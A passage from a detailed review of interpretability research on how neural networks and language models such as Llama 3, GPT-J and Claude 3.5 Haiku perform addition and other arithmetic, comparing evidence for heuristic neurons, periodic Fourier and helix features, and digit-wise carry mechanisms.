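where φ and ψ are fixed angles that differ from neuron to neuron. If φ and ψ are equal within each neuron, the inputs to all the neurons at one frequency depend only on the midpoint of a and b. Plotted for every pair of numbers, they fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it would give a plain circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found a disc in both. In hundreds of further networks,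 the angles had very similar distributions under fixed and ordinary attention.

The relation between the two angles also explains the Pizza's extra factor. Suppose a frequency has many neurons with angles spread evenly around the circle, and each neuron contributes to candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + φ + ψ). If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the average contribution is proportional to the Pizza's score. If they are independent, the factor that depends on a − b averages out, which leaves the Clock's score without any multiplication by attention.

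The evidence that the networks share a first-layer geometry is stronger than the evidence that they compute everything the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that neither of Zhong and colleagues' tests always separates fixed from ordinary attention, but they measured a distance of 0.78 between the two designs in gradient symmetricity, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar designs. The distance for the neurons' angles was below 0.04. They also found that a few neurons under ordinary attention receive products of the kind the Clock needs. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, accordingly places features of both methods in both designs, with the Pizza's in the first layer and the Clock's in later layers and the logits.

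### Many weak votes, one formula

The noisy votes of individual neurons, which He and colleagues described, can add up to a correct method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for neurons with independent random angles. Each neuron contributes between −2 and 2 to a candidate answer, and its contribution to the correct answer averages only about 0.14. But the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

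The number of neurons that share the calculation can vary without the method changing. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, standard training on addition modulo 31 spread the calculation over the equivalent of 154 equally weighted neurons out of 256. When the researchers gave every neuron a training signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254, and the networks still used sums of waves. The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits after standard training and 42% after the modified training, but the formula alone still gave the right answer for every pair of numbers held back from training. The unexplained part of the logits differed considerably between networks with different starting weights, so there was little evidence that they shared a second method.

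The number of neurons and the share of variance explained are therefore not enough to determine whether a network runs a compact algorithm. The modular addition networks are compact because a single formula describes all the votes, so a network with 254 such neurons is hardly more difficult to describe than one with 154. Similarly, the 3,200 important neurons in Llama 3 8B could in principle belong to a single algorithm, if a common formula described them.

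## What is the evidence that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 important neurons in Llama 3 8B one at a time. They found a mixture of rules about ranges, remainders and digits rather than a common formula. They repeated their main experiments on the larger Llama 3 70B (2024) and on two older open models, GPT-J (2021) and Pythia-6.9B (2023).

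Nikankin and colleagues wrote every prompt in the form "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. They ignored remainders in division, so the correct answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. They included no worked examples, because these might have activated components unrelated to arithmetic. To find the circuit, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

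### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

The search began with activation patching on whole MLP layers and attention heads. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", the researchers saved the activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied them across one component at a time. They scored each patch with a measure from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), an earlier search for arithmetic circuits. Let r be the correct answer and r′ the answer to the other prompt, and let P and P* be the probabilities before and after the patch. Then

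effect = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5.

Few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads were used in all four operations, and each copied one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. The two numbers therefore arrive separately, so later layers have to combine them.

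Linear probes gave similar evidence about where the model computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, from about layer 16 of 32 onward. The circuit beyond that point consists mostly of MLP layers, so these layers probably produce the answer.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. They divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit and rescaled the result so that the full model scored 1 and a model with every component averaged scored 0. The circuit's average score, called its faithfulness, was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90, for multiplication. Faithfulness measures how close the correct answer's logit comes to the highest one, which is not the same as accuracy. At this stage the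 circuit contained every MLP layer in full, so the result doesn't show that a small part of the model is enough to do arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues next patched single neurons in the last 16 layers and ranked them by their average effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer (about 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 neurons across the 16 layers) and replacing the rest with their averages was enough for high faithfulness. The ranking differed between operations. When the lists for two operations were combined, an average of 54% of the neurons were on both, so the researchers treated each operation as having a separate circuit.

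### What a single neuron does

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. In a plot for subtraction, a neuron that responds to a range of results produces a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digit of the first number produces evenly spaced stripes.

They then used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits directly to the neuron's output vector. This lists the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. Many neurons fitted one or more of five types of rule.

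| Type | Condition | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | An addition neuron for results in the 250s; its ten most favoured tokens are 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13; it favours 585, 936 and 546 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits are in certain places | An addition neuron for results with 6 as the tens digit; it favours 164, 163 and 464 |
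| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | A subtraction neuron that favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small, unrelated set | A division neuron for results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

All five examples are direct heuristics, whose output vectors favour answers that fit the rule. Indirect heuristics respond to a property of one number, and their output vectors often don't favour any sensible set of answers. For instance, one neuron in layer 16 is active in additions when the numbers are small, but the tokens it favours most include 922 and 873, which are too large to be the sum of two small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons provide information to later layers. The first MLP layer also has neurons that respond to properties of single tokens, such as being a number above 100 or ending in 8.

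The comparison to a vote therefore fits the direct heuristics better than the indirect ones. The mechanism is also partly sequential, because neurons in later layers can use what earlier ones have computed.

### Matching neurons to rules

Thousands of neurons are too many to sort by eye from their plots, so Nikankin and colleagues automated the matching of neurons to rules. The procedure takes one neuron and one rule, such as "the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180".

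1. Measure the neuron's activation on every pair of numbers.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. This gives the neuron's contribution to that answer.
3. List the prompts that satisfy the rule and count them. About 4,200 subtractions with numbers up to 300 have results between 150 and 180.
4. List the same number of prompts on which the neuron has its highest values.
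5. Accept the match if the two lists have at least 60% of their prompts in common.

A neuron can match several rules. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule, and most of the rest had no pattern the researchers could identify.

The 60% threshold is easier to reach by chance for some rules than for others. Fewer than a tenth of all subtractions have results between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to the size of the result would fall far short of 60%. But about half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would reach about 50% by chance. Nikankin and colleagues had no list of correct matches to check against, so they chose the threshold by estimating the false matches and misses by hand.

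### How the votes reach 158

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is active on "226 − 68 =", but it doesn't distinguish 158 from other numbers in that range. Two invented rules can complete the example, one favouring numbers that end in 8 and the other favouring numbers between 140 and 160. Only 158 has support from the neuron and both rules. The number 148 is below the neuron's range, 168 is too large for the second rule, and 157 doesn't end in 8, so each has support from only two of the three.

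In the model, votes also differ in size, because each is the neuron's activation multiplied by an entry in its output vector. If every rule adds 1 to the logits it favours, 158 totals 3 and leads 157 by 1. If the last-digit neuron responds weakly to this prompt and adds only 0.1, the same rules apply but the totals are 2.1 and 2.0. Another neuron that adds 0.2 to the logit of 157 is then enough to make the model give the wrong answer.

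### Removing the heuristics

If the model adds up such votes, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect the prompts that satisfy its rule. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set all its neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not. The model had answered all of these prompts correctly before. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, it fell less on the second group.

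The model thus still solved about two thirds of the affected problems. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to part of the range their rule covers, so removing them makes no difference there. Several types of heuristic also apply to each prompt, and the others may be enough when one is removed.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they used the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which heuristics applied, then removed the neurons that best matched them. In all four models, accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons with heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons that matched applicable heuristics from each of the later layers brought accuracy close to zero.

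This result is the best causal evidence for the account, because the labels predict which neurons matter for a given prompt. It is weaker evidence that the neurons act as a collection of separate heuristics. The researchers chose which neurons to remove partly by the correct answer, and many of those neurons raise that answer's logit directly, so removing them would lower accuracy even if they belonged to a single organised procedure. Ablating the key frequencies of the modular addition network also ruins its accuracy, even though that network runs one algorithm.

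### Why some answers are wrong

The four models differed greatly in how many prompts they answered correctly.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models' results for division look better than they are, since half of the division problems have 0 as their answer.

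Nikankin and colleagues considered whether Llama 3 8B makes errors because too few heuristics apply to some prompts, or because enough apply but give the correct answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit, as the second explanation predicts.

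The second result is only modest evidence, because the difference was small and came from 100 prompts. The comparison also covers only the support for the correct answer. Whether the model answers 158 also depends on how much support 157 and 148 have, so measuring the gap between the correct answer and its closest competitor would test the voting account more directly.

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, but their results for Llama 3 70B make this less certain. This larger model showed the same kind of heuristics and got 99% of multiplications right, though it was worse at division. A large enough set of heuristics can apparently be very accurate over a limited range of numbers.

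### How the heuristics develop during training

A model could use one method early in training and replace it later, as the modular addition network does when it moves from memorised answers to the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues could check for this in Pythia-6.9B because its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study, to the final one at step 143,000.

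Some of the final model's heuristic neurons already matched the same rule at step 23,000 as at the end of training, and the share that did rose gradually over the remaining steps. Each earlier checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that didn't last to the end, but the ones that lasted accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed at each checkpoint.

Nikankin and colleagues then removed 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer at each checkpoint. Removing 25 brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely at any of these checkpoints.

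The experiment leaves out the first 16% of training, when the model could have learned and then lost a different method. The model also ended with 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so the results may not describe how a more capable model learns. The gradual growth does agree with *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which tracked the periodic number features that language models develop. Features with periods 2, 5 and 10 strengthened steadily from the start of training on text, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

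### The same neurons in code and word problems

A language model might use different neurons to subtract 68 from 226 than to work out how many of 226 apples are left after 68 are sold. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, comparing the same problems written as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems.

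*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* had already found some evidence of overlap in GPT-J. It ranked the 4,096 entries of an MLP layer's output by their effect on the answer, once for problems written in numerals and once for the same problems in number words. Half of the top 400 entries were the same in both rankings, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

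Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each of the three formats, then kept those near the top of all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less when they were longer. The formats therefore seem to share a core set of neurons, with other neurons mattering mainly in one format.

Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers also kept the shared neurons and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the later MLP layers with their averages. The model then scored close to the full model on addition and subtraction when the lists had 100 to 500 neurons per layer. The earlier layers and all the attention heads remained intact, so the shared neurons are enough only for the last part of the calculation.

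Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. Llama 3 8B, for example, was correct on 97% of multiplications in code but only 75% of those in symbols. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from each successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, both from code to symbols and from word problems to symbols. It repaired 80% to 85% of failures in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

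Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures between formats come from different activations in a shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits. The repairs support this, but they don't show what caused the failures. Many of these neurons directly raise the logit of the answer, so activations from a successful run already favor the right number. The fault could lie in an earlier layer, or in an attention head that passed on poor information about one of the numbers.

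They also applied the matching procedure in each format. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. This share was highest for addition, at 53.9%, and lowest for multiplication, at 20.1%. Random labels would have agreed for only about 5% of addition neurons, so the labels are not arbitrary. An exact match is a strict standard for neurons with several labels, and agreement between pairs of formats was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the evidence that the formats share neurons is stronger than the evidence that those neurons follow the same rules in each format.

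### Categories, correct answers and whole-number tokens

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types of heuristic are human inventions. They grouped patterns they saw in the plots into categories, then counted the neurons that fitted each one. The neuron for results in the 250s matched two ranges, 240 to 270 and 250 to 300, as well as the digit pattern with 5 in the tens place. Another neuron matched the rule "the result is a multiple of 8", but its top ten numbers, which include 96, 192 and 336, are all multiples of 16. The labels are therefore approximate, and a neuron without a label may follow a rule that isn't among the categories.

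A different method confirms some of the categories more clearly than others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a related model trained to follow instructions, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer to each sum and scored how well that effect separated sums with a given property from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score near 0 or 1 means almost perfect separation. For every last digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may instead estimate the overall size of the sum.

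Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9, and found only one clear neuron for division by 2 and one for division by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no factor in common with 10, scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This casts some doubt on how widely such rules matter in addition, where modulo rules about the result were the second most common kind of label in the classification by Naganna and colleagues. The two methods used different models, number ranges and thresholds, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The check also provides no evidence about multiplication, where a rule for multiples of 13 is easier to explain because the product is a multiple of 13 whenever either number is.

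The evidence is also limited because researchers analyze only problems that the model answers correctly. This excludes only 3% of addition problems for Llama 3 8B, but 96% of subtraction problems for Pythia-6.9B. The resulting circuit explains the model's successes, and the failures could involve other components. The repairs between formats are some evidence that the same neurons matter for both successes and failures, at least on problems that the model can solve in another form.

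A last limit is that these findings may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The school method of addition works on one digit at a time, whereas Llama 3 8B receives 226 as a single token and produces 158 as another. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B (2024), on sums with three-digit answers. They found that just before the model wrote the first digit, many neurons in its later layers were sensitive to the hundreds, fewer to the tens and none to the units. The model can leave the remaining digits to later passes, so it doesn't have to produce the whole answer in one pass as Llama 3 8B does.

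Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that the heuristics in Llama 3 8B are partly fragments of a method that treats each digit separately. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9, and a neuron for even results depends only on the last digit. In a small check of the neurons most sensitive to each digit, the rules usually matched that digit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that together calculate sums with periodic features, which the Clock also uses. Both accounts concern closely related models, and the experiments that removed heuristic neurons don't rule them out.

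## What is the evidence that language models use structured methods for addition?

The periodic number features that the Clock algorithm uses also appear in language models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied them in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2-XL is poor at arithmetic, so they first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", where both numbers were at most 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

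### Size and remainder

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to measure what each layer adds to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520, then rewrote these contributions as sums of waves. Waves with long periods (low frequencies) favour all numbers of roughly the right size. The short-period waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and they favour numbers with the right remainder.

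For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with period 10 gives 98, 108 and 118 the same score and gives 107 and 109 lower scores. A wave with a long period gives 108 and 109 nearly the same score, but it only needs to score 108 above 98 and 118. In this example, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to identify 108.

The researchers then removed low or high frequencies from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both.

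| Layers changed | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers thus supply most of the information about size, and the attention layers are more important for the remainder. The errors fit this division. Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6. However, both kinds of layer must carry some information about the remainder, because removing high frequencies from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when the attention layers are intact, but by 51 points when high frequencies have already been removed from the attention layers.

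The mechanism depended on pre-training, the model's original training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, had no strong short waves and often missed the answer by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small, trained the same way, reached 54%. It reached 100% in all five runs when it was given fixed token vectors from a pre-trained model and learned everything else from scratch. Those vectors contain strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They also contain other information about numbers, so the experiment shows that pre-trained vectors help but not that the waves are the reason.

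Fine-tuning on a single task could also have produced a mechanism that ordinary language models lack. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested GPT-J and Phi-2 (2023) without fine-tuning, giving them four worked examples in the prompt, and again found a few dominant waves in the layers' outputs. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they could examine only the answers, and every error was a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence of periodic features, because any method that gets only the tens digit wrong makes the same kind of error.

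### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed that language models use a form of the Clock. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far better than in the experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300 and prompts without instructions.

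The proposal starts with a formula for the vector at a number's token:

vector for a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket contains nine functions of a, and C is a matrix of fitted coefficients that turns them into a vector of the model's usual length. With only one period, the formula describes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. If the period is 10, 6 and 36 are at the same point on the circle, but 36 is three turns higher. The full formula has four circles that share one line. The number 36 is at the starting point of the circle for period 2, and it is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.36 of a turn round the circles for periods 5, 10 and 100.

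The choice of periods depended partly on judgement. GPT-J's vectors had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but several long periods were also prominent, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They therefore relied more on activation patching than on the peaks.

Suppose GPT-J is working on 20 + 59. The researchers replace its vector for 20 with the helix formula's vector for 36 and measure how much the logit of 95, the sum of 36 and 59, rises. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, and at the best layer for each method, the helix raised the logit of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector. Three alternatives raised it less than the helix did. Nine directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the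 vectors vary most, raised it by 6.13, the circles without the line by 6.83, and a polynomial in a by 3.09.

Two checks make it unlikely that the helix succeeds merely because its formula is flexible. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the remaining 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix from GPT-J's vectors also harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But the helix did worse than PCA on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 against 6.65, and whole-number division by 5. The vectors therefore seem to hold information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

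Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model would add on circles when a line looks simpler. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very closely, yet adding positions along this line gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are close together on a line from 0 to 99, so small inaccuracies can change the answer. A circle with period 10 leaves more room for error because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart.

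### Four steps in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its method for a + b as follows.

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, with some help from attention heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert this helix into logits.

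The evidence for the second step is that patching 20 of the 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly carried a and b, five sent the helix for the sum directly to the logits, and four did both. For the third step, the helix for a + b described the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well from layer to layer, and these MLPs affected the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19, the MLPs acted more directly on the logits. At some layers, the nine functions of the helix for a + b matched the last token's vector better than 27 directions from PCA.

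This order has some support from a larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B (2022). Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens after each of the model's attention and MLP layers. The numbers from the question appeared as top predictions only after attention layers, and for larger sums the correct answer didn't approach the top until about layer 35 of 44. This is consistent with attention moving the numbers and MLPs combining them, but it isn't evidence for or against helices.

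Kantamneni and Tegmark then kept the activations of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total, and replaced the others with averages. The model still completed 80% of prompts correctly. They modelled the input to each of the 4,587 neurons as a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves had the same four periods. With these modelled inputs in place, the neurons performed about 75% as well as with their real inputs.

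The formula for a neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 10,000 sums it has to cover. But each neuron has its own 27, and the fit gives no way to predict one neuron's numbers from another's. By contrast, in the network for addition modulo 113, the frequency a neuron responds to determines which waves it can add to the logits.

GPT-J's mistakes are another clue. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Missed carries don't seem to be the cause, because sums that need a carry were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the errors probably arise in the fourth step. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also get high logits. Smaller numbers also tend to get higher logits,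 which explains why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

### The step that nobody has isolated

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices for a and b go into layers 14 to 18 and that the helix for a + b comes out. They suspect that the MLPs combine the two angles using the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate that calculation. Without it, the evidence doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, which also starts and ends with positions on circles but combines them differently.

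Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not show that the Clock is the only method in use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect than in the other two models, although the helix for a single number worked well. This is a serious gap because Llama 3.1 8B is by far the most accurate of the three. They think it probably uses modified or additional methods, perhaps because its neurons multiply two quantities together, whereas each neuron in GPT-J applies a simple function to one quantity.

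### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* supplies some of the missing evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months on a circle, but the model does not find the answer by moving six places around it.

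The researchers showed this by patching a small part of the vector at layer 18, where the two inputs merge. When they copied that part from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all questions about months, this second patch produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases. It often produced the correct sum even for questions that the model got wrong, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

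Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to find waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in ordinary additions, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months. For "four months after March", setting the waves to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally had the expected effect. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, so other information at that layer probably also affects the answer. The 28 neurons that calculate the sum fall into separate groups, each responsible for one period.

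The result strengthens the case for periodic addition in Llama 3.1 8B, because the same mechanism works in tasks that contain no plus sign. It also shows that a model can have a circle in its representations without using that circle to calculate. The months form a loop of 12, but the model adds them using the periods of ordinary decimal numbers. Finding a helix for the inputs is therefore only a first step, and the patching and neuron results for the sum are more important evidence.

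### Two paths to 95

Anthropic used attribution graphs to study a larger and more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains parallel paths. A rough path combines features for numbers near 36 and near 60 into a feature for sums near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, combining 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Another path has intermediate precision.

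Each path has what Anthropic calls lookup table features in the middle. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Such features amount to a memorised addition table for single digits. Others do the same for approximate sizes, for instance when a number near 36 is added to one near 60.

A short argument explains why the model needs this intermediate step. The input to a feature is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b, f(a) + g(b), and the feature is active if the total is positive. Suppose that a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then

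f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) > 0

The same four terms also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those inputs must be positive, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature computed directly from the two numbers therefore can't respond only when the sum is 5. The model first has to recognise particular pairs and then group those with the same sum.

Anthropic tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features' activations. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. The exact digits are therefore weaker evidence than the separation of the two paths.

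The lookup features also work outside explicit sums. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a list of scientific references, when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A reusable procedure for adding last digits would explain this, but a memorised answer to "36+59=" would not.

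When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for 95 in that conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum on its own. According to Anthropic, a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

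Anthropic calls the separate parts heuristics and found no single step-by-step program. The two paths could still form an algorithm if one always got the last digit right and the other's estimate of the sum was always off by less than five, but a graph for one prompt is not enough to establish that.

### A group of neurons for each digit

The last-digit path handles the units separately, and models might handle the tens and hundreds separately too. Baeumel and colleagues looked for a group of neurons for each digit column in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B (2024), all of which have to produce a three-digit answer as a single token. They scored each neuron by how well its activation identified the pair of digits in one column. For example, a neuron belongs to the units group if it responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units column.

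The researchers then replaced one group's activations during a sum with the same group's activations from another sum. For example, if they replace activations during 123 + 456 = 579 with those from 123 + 562 = 685, the answer should become 575 for the units group, 589 for the tens and 679 for the hundreds. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the 70B model were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

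On average, about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to a digit group, so this is not a compact circuit of a few components. But the changes were selective, which supports the account. Exchanging so many neurons could easily have disturbed the whole answer, yet the probability moved mostly to the number with one changed digit.

Those sums never required a carry, the one part of addition where columns depend on each other. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 347 + 415 = 762. The new last digit comes from 7 + 5 = 12, so a group that also passed on the carry would produce 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Another part of the network must handle the carry, so the digit groups are only part of a method for addition.

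Yan (2025, *Addition in Four Movements*) trained linear probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct. From about layer 19, they detected whether each column produced a carry with nearly 100% accuracy. Yan reads this as a sign that the model calculates in stages. But a units carry occurs when two digits add up to at least 10, and a linear probe can do that addition itself if the model's activations contain both digits. The probes' success therefore shows that information about carries is present, but not that the model calculates a carry.

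### Carries in models that write one digit at a time

Many models split numbers into single digits and write the answer from left to right. This makes addition difficult because carries move from right to left. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to account for the carry from 7 + 5, which raises the sum in the tens column from 9 to 10 and produces another carry.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models use only the next column of digits to predict a carry. Such a model would use the tens digits 4 and 5, which add up to 9, but not the units that might raise this to 10, so it would have to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4. When a model adds two numbers, only a column sum of 9 is ambiguous in this way. With three numbers, the carry can be as large as 2, so column sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous. This would help explain why models are worse at adding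 several numbers. The proposal also fits the neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, which were sensitive to the tens digits but not the units before the model wrote the hundreds digit.

A newer small model may take more digits into account. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B (2025) 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each and examined the vector in its last layer before it wrote a digit. They describe the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

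Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the model should write 6.

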